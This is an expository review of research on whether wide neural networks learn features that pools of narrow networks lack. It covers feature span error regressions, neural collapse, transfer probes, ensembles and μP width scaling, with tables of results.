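The mismatch between blocks is weak evidence that each wide network has its own useful features. When a single component dominates each layer, CKA mostly measures how well those two components align. The layers could share every other feature and still get a low score, as in the headlight example with one direction multiplied by ten. The probe results also don't suggest that the block layers add much information about the class.

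Nguyen and colleagues found suggestive evidence that doesn't depend on a similarity score by comparing networks' accuracy on individual images across many seeds. Greater width or depth helped most on images that smaller networks classified correctly with many seeds but not all. Some smaller networks already classified those images correctly, so the improvement on them did not require a feature that all smaller networks lacked. Larger networks were less likely to classify some other images correctly.

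## Regression tests of whether pooled narrow networks reproduce wide-network features

The similarity studies compared networks two at a time, so they could not show which features a group of narrow networks covers together. To test this, Duzgun and colleagues (July 2024) pooled the last-layer features of up to 254 narrow networks and tried to predict each feature of one wide network from the pool. They concluded that even large pools fail to capture some of the wide network's features. Their measurements support this only when the narrow networks are less than half as wide as the wide one, and the large failures occur where the narrow networks had not fitted their own training data.

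### Feature span error

Call the pooled features f₁, f₂, … and one feature of the wide network g. Duzgun and colleagues predict g by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients cₖ that minimise

Σ (g − Σₖ cₖfₖ)² + (λ/2) Σₖ cₖ²

where the first sum runs over images. They set the penalty λ by leave-one-out cross-validation: for each candidate value, they predict every image from a fit to all the others, and they keep the value with the smallest error. R² is the share of g's variance that the prediction reproduces. The feature span error (FSE) averages the remainder over all n features of the wide network:

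FSE = (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − R²ⱼ)

An FSE of 0 means the pool spans every wide-network feature, while an FSE of 1 means it predicts those features no better than each feature's average would.

The headlight layers compared earlier, a wide one with h₁ and h₂ and a narrow one with only h₁, give a small example. The narrow layer reproduces h₁ perfectly. Its best prediction of h₂, ignoring the penalty, is 0.5h₁ − 0.25, which explains two-thirds of the variance. The FSE is the average of 0 and 1/3, or about 0.17. The part of h₂ that the regression fails to reproduce is the feature residual:

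| Headlights (x₁, x₂) | h₂ | Prediction from h₁ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The residual is negative exactly when one headlight is lit, so it is the feature that the program needs and the narrow layer lacks. The same two layers have a CKA of 0.98. FSE shows the difference more clearly, but 0.17 could still be read as a modest loss. If a useful feature accounted for 1% of the variance of every neuron, a pool that missed it completely would have an FSE only 0.01 higher.

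Two wide networks trained from different seeds do not reproduce each other's features perfectly either. Duzgun and colleagues therefore predict the wide network's features from those of a second wide network and use that error as a baseline. The feature span gap is the pool's FSE minus this baseline. A positive gap means that the pool predicts the wide network's features less accurately than the second wide network does.

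### Results on images and text

Duzgun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They also trained a four-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional hidden state on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scaled the width of every layer by α = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and, for the image classifiers, 1/16, keeping the depth fixed. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately at each width and averaged the results over four seeds.

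Each pool of narrow networks matched the wide network in total parameters and therefore had more features than the wide network, up to 8,128 for ResNet-18. The regression used the 50,000 training images, so there were several images per coefficient even with the largest pool.

The errors below come from the cross-validation. The accuracies are those of single networks on their training images.

| α | Networks in pool | ResNet-18 training accuracy | ResNet-18 FSE | VGG-16 training accuracy | VGG-16 FSE |
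|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 1 | 99.99% | 0.0236 | 99.98% | 0.0084 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 99.98% | 0.0201 | 99.80% | 0.0079 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 99.81% | 0.0327 | 98.11% | 0.0143 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 96.12% | 0.0967 | 90.12% | 0.0734 |
| 1/16 | 254 or 251 | 86.81% | 0.1885 | 75.66% | 0.2116 |

In both designs, four half-width networks reproduced the wide network's features slightly better than a second wide network did, so by this measure they miss nothing. The comparison favours them a little, because they supply 1,024 features from four seeds, while the second wide network supplies 512 from one. Two wide networks would have been a fairer baseline. Quarter-width networks came within one percentage point of the second wide network.

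The narrowest pools are clearly worse, although they still explain 81% of the variance in ResNet-18's features and 79% in VGG-16's. The second wide network explains about 98% and 99%, respectively. Having more features does not help, since the pool at α = 1/16 has eight times as many features as the half-width pool but its error is nine times as large. The transformer results follow the same pattern, with a close match at half width and a clear gap at α = 1/8.

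The gap depends on training. When Duzgun and colleagues repeated the regression on untrained networks, the pools reproduced the wide network's features well at every width, and the fit improved as α fell. This is expected if the neurons of untrained wide and narrow networks are random draws from similar populations. The result rules out small layer size alone as the cause of a large FSE.

They also ran the regression in the other direction. A wide network reproduced the features of half-width networks well, but for networks at α = 1/8 and 1/16 it did much worse than a pool of other networks of the same narrow width. The pool had the same number of features as the wide network, so its advantage did not come from having more of them. The result agrees with the earlier CKA sweep by Kornblith and colleagues, in which narrow networks resembled each other more than they resembled the widest one.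 Both results suggest that the widest network does not just add features to those the narrow networks learn.

### What the missing part contributes to accuracy

A pool could miss a fifth of the variance without losing anything useful, so Duzgun and colleagues trained linear probes on the pooled features and on the wide network's features, and compared their accuracy on test images and sentences. Below half width, the probes on pooled features were less accurate than those on the single wide network's features, and the difference grew as α fell. Without pooling, test accuracy fell from 95.3% at full width to 84.3% at α = 1/16 for ResNet-18, and from 94.0% to 76.5% for VGG-16. The transformer's accuracy fell from 81.1% at full width to 73.8% at α = 1/8.

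They then added the wide network's residuals to the pooled features, and accuracy rose. They took this as a sign that the residuals contain important features that the pool lacks, but the rise was almost inevitable. Each residual is a wide feature minus a weighted sum of pooled features, so a probe that receives both can add the sum back and recover the wide feature exactly. The probe therefore has access to all the features of the wide network, which was already more accurate than the pool.

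The reverse experiment is more informative because, by the same algebra, adding the narrow networks' residuals to the wide features amounts to adding the whole narrow pool. Doing so left accuracy the same or lowered it. The narrowest networks have features that the wide network lacks, but those features don't seem to help with the task the networks were trained on.

Duzgun and colleagues also trained probes on the residuals alone, using the narrowest networks of each design. Untrained networks served as the comparison:

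| Features given to the probe | Transformer | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of the wide network | 51.0% | 53.5% | 56.4% |
| Untrained wide network | 51.4% | 28.7% | 19.0% |
| Residual of the narrow pool | 31.5% | 17.8% | 40.1% |
| Untrained narrow pool | 47.0% | 34.3% | 47.5% |

Guessing would give about 33% on MNLI and 10% on CIFAR-10. The wide network's residual is far more useful than an untrained wide network in the image classifiers, but no better in the transformer. VGG-16's lead of 37 points shrinks to 9 when the residual is compared with the untrained narrow pool, which has many more features than the untrained wide network.

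These probe results depend heavily on whether each side fits the training labels. In ordinary least squares, the residual is uncorrelated, on the images used for the fit, with every weighted sum of the predictors. If some weighted sum of the pooled features reproduced the class labels, the wide network's residual would have no linear relation to the labels, and a probe trained on it could only guess. So the probe's success on the wide network's residual partly reflects the pool's failure to fit the labels. The wide network does fit nearly all of them, which pushes the narrow pool's residual towards chance whatever features it contains. (The ridge penalty makes both statements approximate, and the 40.1% for VGG-16 shows that the approximation can be poor.)

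### The narrowest networks did not fit their training data

The gap is tiny while the narrow networks classify nearly all their training images correctly. It widens at α = 1/8, where training accuracy falls to 96% for ResNet-18 and 90% for VGG-16, and is largest at α = 1/16, where accuracy falls to 87% and 76%. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million parameters at full width but about 44,000 at α = 1/16, fewer than the number of training images. Because width and underfitting change together, the experiment can't show which of them produces the gap.

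Underfitting is also an effect of width, but it differs from the effect Duzgun and colleagues describe, in which wide networks learn particular features that narrow ones cannot. If the narrow networks are instead underfitting, they may have much the same features in a cruder form, either because training has not yet sharpened them enough to separate the classes or because there are too few neurons to do so. Both accounts predict a larger FSE and a less accurate probe.

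Training accuracy does not account for every difference in the table. The eighth-width VGG-16 networks fit their training data less well than the eighth-width ResNets, yet their gap is slightly smaller (0.065 against 0.073). The half-width transformers had a training accuracy of 83.6%, against 86.5% for the full-width transformer, but a pool of them still matched it well, so a small shortfall in fit does not always produce a gap.

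The transformer experiment is a doubtful confirmation for another reason. In its first version, wide and narrow transformers performed about equally well. Duzgun and colleagues attributed this to the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each of about 50,000 vocabulary entries, which gave even the narrow models many parameters. In the full-width model, such a table holds about 6.4 million numbers, roughly five times as many as the four transformer layers together. Width made a notable difference to accuracy only after they removed the embedding layer and gave the models the hidden representations of a pretrained network as input.

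They explain that they wanted settings where wide networks perform much better, so that they could find out why. That is a reasonable way to choose a setting to study, but it means the text experiment isn't independent evidence that width matters. Removing the embedding layer also removed most of the narrow models' parameters, so the comparison again confounds narrowness with poor fit.

### Neural collapse

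There is a further reason why FSE may depend on how well the networks fit. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described what happens when an image classifier continues to train after it has classified every training image correctly. The last-layer features of each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages move to equal distances from one another. They called this neural collapse. A common measure of it is

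NC1 = (variance within classes) / (variance between class averages)

At NC1 = 0.01, about 1% of the variance in the last layer is within classes. When collapse is complete, each feature depends only on the image's class.

Suppose one network recognises cars by their wheels and another by their headlights. If both have collapsed, each last-layer feature has one value for all the cars in the training photographs, another for all the ships, and so on. A regression on those photographs can therefore predict either network's features from the other's without error, even though the networks rely on different parts of a car. The difference would appear only on other photographs, such as one where the wheels are hidden.

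For a fully collapsed wide network, FSE on training images measures how well the pool can reproduce the classes. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let there be ten equally common classes, and let a feature have the value a_c on class c, with an average of zero over the classes. Suppose that the pool supplies only a predicted class, which is right with probability q and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other nine. When the pool predicts c, the best estimate of the feature is

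q · a_c + ((1 − q)/9) · (−a_c) = a_c · (10q − 1)/9

because the values for the other nine classes add up to −a_c. The share of variance explained is then ((10q − 1)/9)². At q = 0.91 this is 0.81, which leaves an FSE of 0.19. That is almost exactly the result for ResNet-18 at α = 1/16, where single networks classified 87% of the training images correctly and a pool might well do better. The result at α = 1/8 corresponds to q = 0.955, close to the 96% of single networks there.

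The match may be a coincidence, since real features contain more information than a predicted class. But it shows that classification errors could produce a gap of the observed size even if no features were missing.

### Did these networks collapse?

Duzgun and colleagues did not measure collapse, so the evidence is indirect. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that ResNet-18 fails to collapse on CIFAR-10's test images. If collapse lowers FSE, the baseline should then be higher on test images than on training images. It is, rising from 0.024 to 0.051 for ResNet-18 and from 0.008 to 0.069 for VGG-16.

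The gaps on the two sets of images are as follows:

| α | ResNet-18, training images | ResNet-18, test images | VGG-16, training images | VGG-16, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.0035 | −0.0095 | −0.0005 | −0.0186 |
| 1/4 | 0.0091 | 0.0102 | 0.0059 | −0.0036 |
| 1/8 | 0.0731 | 0.0707 | 0.0650 | 0.0440 |
| 1/16 | 0.1649 | 0.1340 | 0.2032 | 0.1396 |

On test images, the quarter-width VGG-16 pool did better than a second wide network. The gap at α = 1/16 shrank in both designs but remained large, so memorised training labels cannot fully explain it. Agreement about classes could still explain all of it, since the wide networks classified about 95% of the test images correctly and the narrowest ones far fewer.

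Duzgun and colleagues suspected that error differed between training and test images because the networks had been fitted to the training images. They therefore fitted a "shuffled" regression to 85% of each set. Its errors on the held-out images nearly equalled the cross-validation errors, at 0.0281 and 0.0279 for the ResNet-18 baseline. If the held-out images were the remaining 15% of each set, 7,500 came from the training set and only 1,500 from the test set. Averaging the original errors (0.0236 for training images and 0.0505 for test images) in those proportions also gives 0.0281. The shuffled errors for the other ResNet-18 pools lie within about 0.003 of the same kind of average. The shuffled result therefore does not show that the networks agree as well on new images as on training images, and the original test errors are the ones to use for new images.

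However, collapse was probably incomplete in Duzgun and colleagues' wide ResNets. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained plain networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Training accuracy reached 100% by the tenth epoch (pass through the training data), but NC1 stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs. An NC1 of 0.076 means that about 7% of the variance lies within classes. Rupa also trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, because training on altered copies of the images works against collapse. Duzgun and colleagues used augmentation. If their wide ResNets kept 7% of their variance within classes, a second wide network could reach an error of 2.4% only by reproducing much of that variation, and FSE would measure more than agreement about classes.

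### How little a fitted last layer contains

A related regression inside single networks suggests that the last layer of a well-fitted classifier is easy to predict even without full collapse. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) predicted a wide last layer from random subsets of its neurons. With 512 neurons and CIFAR-10, about 100 were enough to fit the training set and bring R² close to 1; with 1,024 neurons and CIFAR-100, about 200 were enough. The residuals looked like independent noise. Beyond a certain width, additional neurons seem mostly to copy features that the layer already has.

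This redundancy appeared only if the network fitted its training set and was trained with weight decay. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Doimo and colleagues widened ResNet-50 until its last layer had 8,192 neurons, but it still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Half of those neurons reproduced the layer less fully than small subsets had on CIFAR.

A subset of neurons from a wide layer differs from a narrow network because every layer before it is still wide. This difference matters in practice, because when Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a network too narrow to fit CIFAR-10, its test error did not fall. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that narrow networks would learn the same features, but it helps to interpret the near-zero gaps at α = 1/2 and 1/4. If the wide last layer contains few independent features, a pool whose members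 fit the training set can reproduce it easily, and earlier layers may still differ. The regression would be a harder test on ImageNet, where the last layer is less redundant.

Collapse may also explain the finding that wide networks miss features of very narrow ones. A narrow network that has not finished separating the classes still represents variation within each class, such as background colour. A wide network may have removed that variation from its last layer. That layer would then fail to predict the narrow network's features, even if earlier layers had computed them.

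### Width changes how collapse happens

If width affects when or how much networks collapse, differences in collapse could produce part of the gap. In Rupa's experiments, wider networks collapsed sooner. When training switched from cross-entropy to squared error after 200 epochs, NC1 fell below 0.01 after an average of 383 epochs at width 128 and 257 epochs at width 1,024, across three seeds. Networks of different widths can therefore be at different stages of collapse after the same number of epochs.

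Theoretical results are mixed on whether neural collapse depends on width. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves collapse for networks with a wide first layer, smooth activation functions and at least two linear layers at the end. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, found that a sufficiently wide first layer guarantees collapse in three-layer networks at the minimum of the training objective. For two-layer networks, their sufficient condition depends on the number of images, the dimension of the images and how clearly the classes differ, but not on width.

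Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, studied how collapse builds up from layer to layer in trained networks without nonlinear functions. For L layers of width N, they derive

NC1 at the last layer ≈ NC1 of the input × e^(−rL/N)

where the rate r depends on the data and the architecture. If r stayed the same, a network that cut the ratio to a quarter would cut it only to a half at twice the width. So in this model, wider networks keep more variation within classes at a given depth. This does not contradict Rupa's result, which concerns how soon a network reaches a fixed level of collapse. Gawade and colleagues also assume a symmetry among classes that real data generally lacks. Neither result settles whether a wide ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 would be more or less collapsed than a narrow one.

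### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest control to add would predict the wide network's features from the ten class labels alone. If the labels explained about 98% of the variance in ResNet-18, the baseline would measure little besides agreement about classes. If they explained much less, the second wide network's success would show that networks share features beyond the labels.

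A stricter version would subtract the class average from every feature, in both the wide network and the pool, and run the regression on what remains, using images that none of the networks had trained on. A gap in that regression could not come from different class averages, so it would suggest that the networks compute different things about individual images. The test would not show whether width or underfitting caused the difference.

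To separate these two explanations, researchers could train a second wide network, stop it at 87% training accuracy, the level that the narrowest ResNets reached, and use it to predict the fully trained wide network. If it left about 19% of the variance unexplained, underfitting would be enough to explain the gap. If the unexplained variance stayed close to the baseline, narrowness would be the better explanation. Researchers could also make the task so easy that even networks at α = 1/16 fit it completely, then check whether the gap remains. A firm answer would require both experiments, because a partly trained wide network may fail on different images from a fully trained narrow one.

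The influence of collapse also depends on the layer and dataset. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) reports that variation within classes falls steadily through the earlier layers and then levels off, so features from an early layer would retain more of it. The paper also reports no significant fall in that variation during training on CIFAR-100, so repeating the regression on that dataset would reduce the influence of collapse. Using the features for a task with different classes would also reduce it.

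No replication of the regression experiments, and none of these controls, appears to have been published by October 2026. The evidence from real data is therefore limited to two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and one modified transformer, all much smaller than current models. (The paper's remaining experiment uses a synthetic task designed so that narrow networks fail to learn some of the signals.)

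## Tests on new tasks

Duzgun and colleagues tested features on the task their networks had learned, so a feature that does not help with that task does not improve the result. Other researchers freeze a trained network and fit a linear probe to its features on a new task, with different labels, different images or both. A network does well on this test if it has kept information that its training did not require.

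### Features that the training task does not need

Suppose the headlight program is trained to distinguish cars with both headlights lit from cars with both dark, and sees no other cars. One network may learn x₁ and another x₂. The two numbers are equal in every training photograph, so each feature predicts the other perfectly, and a regression would not show that either network lacks a feature the other has. Now suppose the new task is to count the lit headlights, x₁ + x₂, in photographs where all four combinations are equally common. Either feature alone explains half the variance in the count, and the two together explain all of it.

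Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, put this in general terms. Let C_P(Φ) be the lowest average loss that a linear classifier can reach with the set of features Φ on data from a distribution P. The set Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if adding it lowers the loss:

C_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C_P(Φ₂)

If training could minimise the average loss on the training distribution P over every possible set of features, two runs might still end with different sets. Combining those sets would not improve performance on P, because the loss would already be at its minimum. But one set could be much more useful than the other on a different distribution.

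*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) gives an extreme example, using a dataset that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2020. Every image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car and the other pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the classes apart. A four-layer network with 256 neurons per layer relied on the digits alone. Swapping the digits reversed nearly all its answers, while swapping the vehicles hardly changed any.

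Yunis then retrained the network many times, each time keeping its weights out of the main directions used in earlier rounds. In late rounds, swapping the vehicle photographs caused errors on more than 60% of the images. The network had therefore already been wide enough to use the photographs, but ordinary training had not required it to. Combining networks from ordinary runs would not have helped much, since Shah and colleagues found that ensembles did not use the vehicles either.

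A network can also contain a feature without using it. Yunis trained probes to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks from early rounds. The probes were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on networks from late rounds were right 69% of the time.

How much a network discards depends on weight decay as well as width. Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they froze the features and trained a probe on CIFAR-100, accuracy was only 29.2% with weight decay, compared with 49.7% without it. This fits the finding by Doimo and colleagues that the last layer becomes highly redundant only with weight decay. A comparison of widths at one setting of weight decay may therefore not hold at another.

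### One wide network against one narrow network

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, looked for extra features in wide networks that were no better than narrow ones at their training task. They used activation atlases, which show what kinds of input a whole layer responds to. To make an atlas, they recorded a layer's activations on the training images and arranged them on a plane, with similar activations close together. They divided the plane into a 15 × 15 grid and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they searched for an artificial image that would push the layer's activations in that direction.

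Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained two networks on MNIST that differed only in the width of the last hidden layer, which had 20 neurons in one and 2,048 in the other. Both classified 99.0% of the test digits correctly. In the wide network's atlas, some digits split into smaller clusters, such as 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossing line. The narrow network's atlas showed none of these clusters. On CIFAR-10, where they varied the width of every layer, the wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. The narrow network did not, although it was slightly more accurate (83% against 82%).

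These pictures are only weak evidence that the narrow networks lack the features. An atlas flattens a layer to two dimensions, so a direction with little variance can be missing from the picture even if a linear probe could detect it. Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not train a probe to recognise closed 4s.

They did train probes for two other changes of task. In one, they shifted MNIST digits sideways by every possible number of pixels, wrapping them around at the edges, and trained networks to predict the shift. They then froze the networks and trained a new last layer to classify the digit. The networks had roughly the same number of parameters and ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 hidden layers of 250. All predicted the shift about equally well, but the wider ones were much better at classifying the digit.

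Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggest that some of this effect comes from a bottleneck. The images have 784 pixels, and accuracy on the digits rose quickly until the width reached 784, then more gradually. At that width, the probe did no better than a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. At smaller widths it did worse, so the narrow networks had lost information about the digit or put it in a form that a linear probe could not use. Up to a width of 784, wider networks did better because they preserved more of the input, which is different from learning a new feature.

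The narrower networks were also deeper, so information about the digit's identity could be lost in more layers. In a network that classifies images by shift, different digits with the same shift belong to the same class, and neural collapse removes variation within a class. In Gawade and colleagues' formula for linear networks, collapse depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is 160 times higher for 20 layers of 250 units than for one layer of 2,000. Depth could therefore account for part of the difference.

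Above 784 neurons, the probes were more accurate than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, and Gilboa and Gur-Ari took this as a sign that wide networks learn useful features. An untrained layer might have given the same result, because a linear classifier is often more accurate with 2,000 random ReLU features than with 784 pixels. The probe experiments did not include an untrained network, so we can't tell from them whether the improvement came from learned features or would also have occurred with random ones.

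The other change of task kept the depth fixed. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained convolutional networks to distinguish three broad categories from CIFAR-100 (aquatic mammals, fish and flowers). They then trained a new last layer to distinguish the 15 classes within those categories, such as beavers and dolphins. The width of the last hidden layer made almost no difference to accuracy on the three categories, but wider layers gave higher accuracy on the 15 classes. This is better evidence that a wide network can retain more detail than a single narrow network that is equally accurate on the original task. It does not establish that the wide network retains more than several narrow networks combined, since each narrow network might retain different details. No later study seems to have repeated either test with a pool of narrow networks.

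### One wide network against a pool

Zhang and Bottou compared wide networks with pools on a much larger scale. They trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also trained single networks two and four times as wide. They then froze all the networks and trained linear probes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs labelled by species. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

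| Features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 | 90.57 |
| One network, twice as wide | 93.9 million | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 | 90.86 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 | 92.13 |
| Pool of 2 ResNet-50s | 47 million | 77.57 | 43.26 | 76.10 | 91.86 |
| Pool of 4 ResNet-50s | 94 million | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 | 93.09 |
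| Pool of 10 ResNet-50s | 235 million | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 | 93.75 |

The pool of four has as many parameters as the double-width network. It is only about half a point better on ImageNet, but nine points better on iNaturalist. The pool of ten has fewer parameters than the network four times as wide. It is slightly worse on ImageNet, but 11 points better on iNaturalist.

A pool of four also has twice as many last-layer features as the double-width network, so its probe has more inputs. The pool of two has the same number of features as the double-width network and half the parameters. It is level with that network on ImageNet but almost six points better on iNaturalist, so the number of features cannot explain its lead.

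In these results, width alone does little for the new tasks. Making ResNet-50 four times as wide raised accuracy by 2.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.8 points on iNaturalist. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found a different result, probably because their narrow networks were much smaller. The narrowest network here is a standard classifier, and an effect caused by passing an image through a very narrow layer may not continue once the layers are wide.

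Pools also had an advantage with other network designs. With ResNet-152, a deeper classifier, Zhang and Bottou found that pooling ten networks raised accuracy on iNaturalist from 39.7% to 52.7%, but they had no wider version to compare. Pools of two vision transformers beat larger single transformers when transferred from a larger version of ImageNet to the standard one, but the larger and smaller transformers differed in depth as well as width. Pools also did best overall on linear probes when the networks had trained without labels.

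One objection is that a pool gets more training than a single wide network. Each member goes through the whole training set, so a pool of four makes four passes over the data for every pass the wide network makes. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) addressed this in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* by matching computation. According to Yunis's summary, the narrower networks still did better out of distribution. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of transfer to the sparse representations networks tend to learn, which keep only the features the original task requires.

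Yunis repeated the comparison with pools of ten ResNet-18s (11 million parameters each) and a single network four times as wide (181 million). To save time, Yunis trained them on only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and then trained probes on CIFAR-100. Across five seeds, the wide network averaged 25.1% accuracy and the pool 29.8%. Such low accuracy is unsurprising after training on ten classes. The pool had fewer parameters in total but two and a half times as many last-layer features, so the two sides were less well matched than in Zhang and Bottou's comparison, which used a pool of two.

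Yunis also trained a pool while penalizing each new network for high CKA similarity to a randomly chosen earlier member, which pushed the new network to represent the images differently. This pool reached 35.7% on CIFAR-100, almost six points more than the ordinary pool. That is a large gain, although the figure may be inflated because Yunis reports the best of many penalty settings. The ten ordinary networks had therefore not learned everything that networks of that width could learn from the same images. If an ordinary pool lacks a feature, more varied training of the same narrow networks might still produce it.

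### Why a wide network does not collect the pool's features

A wide network could represent everything that a pool of separately trained networks with the same total width represents. Zhang and Bottou tested whether training would find such a solution. They joined four ResNet-50s at the last layer, trained them together as one network, and compared the result with a pool of the same architecture whose four networks were trained separately. The jointly trained network reached 75.62% on ImageNet and 41.89% on iNaturalist, while the pool reached 78.15% and 46.55%.

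When Zhang and Bottou trained a classifier on each of the joint network's four parts alone, one part reached 74.33% on ImageNet and the others reached 9.25%, 0.96% and 0.40%. Once one part can classify most of the images, the remaining error provides little training signal for the others. Networks trained in separate runs must each solve the task alone, so each learns a full set of working features. These sets are largely redundant on ImageNet but much less so on other tasks.

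In another experiment, Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-18 with a high learning rate and saved five snapshots from a single run. They tested the snapshots on new classes with only one or five labelled examples each. The pooled snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot. Zhang and Bottou concluded that a network learns varied features during training and then loses some of them.

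The wide network can also recover much of what it lacks through fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights to the new task, not just the readout. After fine-tuning on iNaturalist, the double-width network reached 66.72%. Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the four members of the pool separately and then joined their features, which gave 68.42%. The pool's lead fell from nine points with linear probes to less than two. A lack of capacity is therefore an unlikely explanation for the wide network's poor probe results. Its original training had not given it the features, but it learned most of what was missing from the new task's labels.

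### Why the regression test gave a different answer

The pools of narrow networks in these experiments beat wide networks, while the narrowest pools of Duzgun and colleagues did much worse than a wide network. Much of this difference comes from how narrow the networks were. The narrow networks of Zhang and Bottou and of Yunis were a quarter to half as wide as the wide network, and Duzgun and colleagues also found little or no gap at those relative widths. No study here tested a pool of sixteenth-width networks on a new task, so very narrow networks might do worse than a wide network there too.

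How well the narrow networks fit the training data also matters, but their fit relative to the wide network probably matters more than their absolute fit. ResNet-50 does not fit all of ImageNet, yet a pool of ResNet-50s did very well on new tasks. A single ResNet-50 was only about three points less accurate on ImageNet than the network four times as wide, and pooling closed nearly all of that gap. Duzgun and colleagues' narrow networks, which were one-sixteenth as wide as the wide network, trailed it by 11 to 17 points on CIFAR-10 and may not have learned enough about the images for pooling to compensate.

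The test task also affects which differences a comparison can detect. Zhang and Bottou's pools had hardly any lead on ImageNet, which their networks had already learned. Duzgun and colleagues ran both their probes and their regressions on the training task. The close match they found at half width may not extend to new kinds of images, because features that agree on the training images can differ on others. Running the same regression on CIFAR-100 images would test this without retraining.

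A pool can outperform the wide network on a probe and still lack a few of its useful features, if other features make up for them. Zhang and Bottou's definition suggests testing for this by adding the wide network's features to the pool and checking whether the probe improves on the new task. If it improves more than it would with another narrow network's features, that would be evidence that the wide network had something the pool lacked. Their comparisons on ImageNet-trained classifiers do not include this test, but they do contradict the broader claim that a wide network holds more useful features than a pool with the same number of parameters, at least when the pool's members are half as wide.

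## Width sweeps and ensembles of narrow networks

Zhang and Bottou pooled the features of narrow networks. Averaging the networks' outputs is a weaker test of what they cover together, but it needs no regression, and researchers can run it on large models at many widths. They first have to choose how the weights and learning rate scale with width, because under some scaling rules very wide networks stop learning features.

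### Scaling a network without making it lazy

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, and therefore two layers of weights. Let hᵢ(x) be the input to neuron i's nonlinear function φ, and let wᵢ be that neuron's weight in the readout:

f(x) = s · Σᵢ wᵢφ(hᵢ(x))

The readout weights start as random numbers of typical size 1, and the hᵢ also start at a typical size of 1. Two rules for the output scale s and the learning rate η are:

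| Rule | Output scale s | Learning rate η |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent parameterisation | 1/√N | η₀ |
| μP | 1/N | η₀N |

Here η₀ is a constant. Training pushes the neurons in coordinated directions, so their effects on the output add up. If each term in the sum changes by δ, the output changes by sNδ. For the output to change by 1, each term has to change by 1/√N under the first rule (0.01 with 10,000 neurons) and by 1 under μP.

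So under the first rule, the features of a very wide network barely move, which is lazy training. Under μP, they move by a similar amount at every width. The learning rate has to grow with N because the gradient for each weight contains the factor s = 1/N. (An equivalent version of μP rescales the weights instead and keeps the learning rate constant.)

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared the neural tangent and μP scaling rules on CIFAR-10, using four-layer convolutional networks that behaved identically under both rules at width 128. Wider networks learned more slowly and performed worse under the neural tangent rule, but learned slightly faster under μP. Researchers who ignore the scaling rule can therefore mistake a loss of feature learning for an effect of width.

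### Where extra width stops mattering

Vyas and colleagues then used μP to find the width beyond which networks hardly change. They treated the widest network as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one, and mostly trained on fresh data so that memorisation would not affect the results. The approximate widths needed were:

| Task | Network | Training | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (images like those in CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
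| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (predicting hidden words) | Four-layer transformer | One pass | 4,000 |

These widths are all within the range that people use in practice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

The agreement went beyond the loss, as the networks' outputs for individual held-out images and words also moved steadily closer to those of the widest network as width increased. The same was true of their kernels, which measure how similar a layer's representations of each pair of images are, and of the transformers' attention maps, which record how strongly each position in a text draws on every other. In the ResNets, the distribution of hᵢ across a layer started as a bell curve and changed during training to a different shape, which was almost the same at every width.

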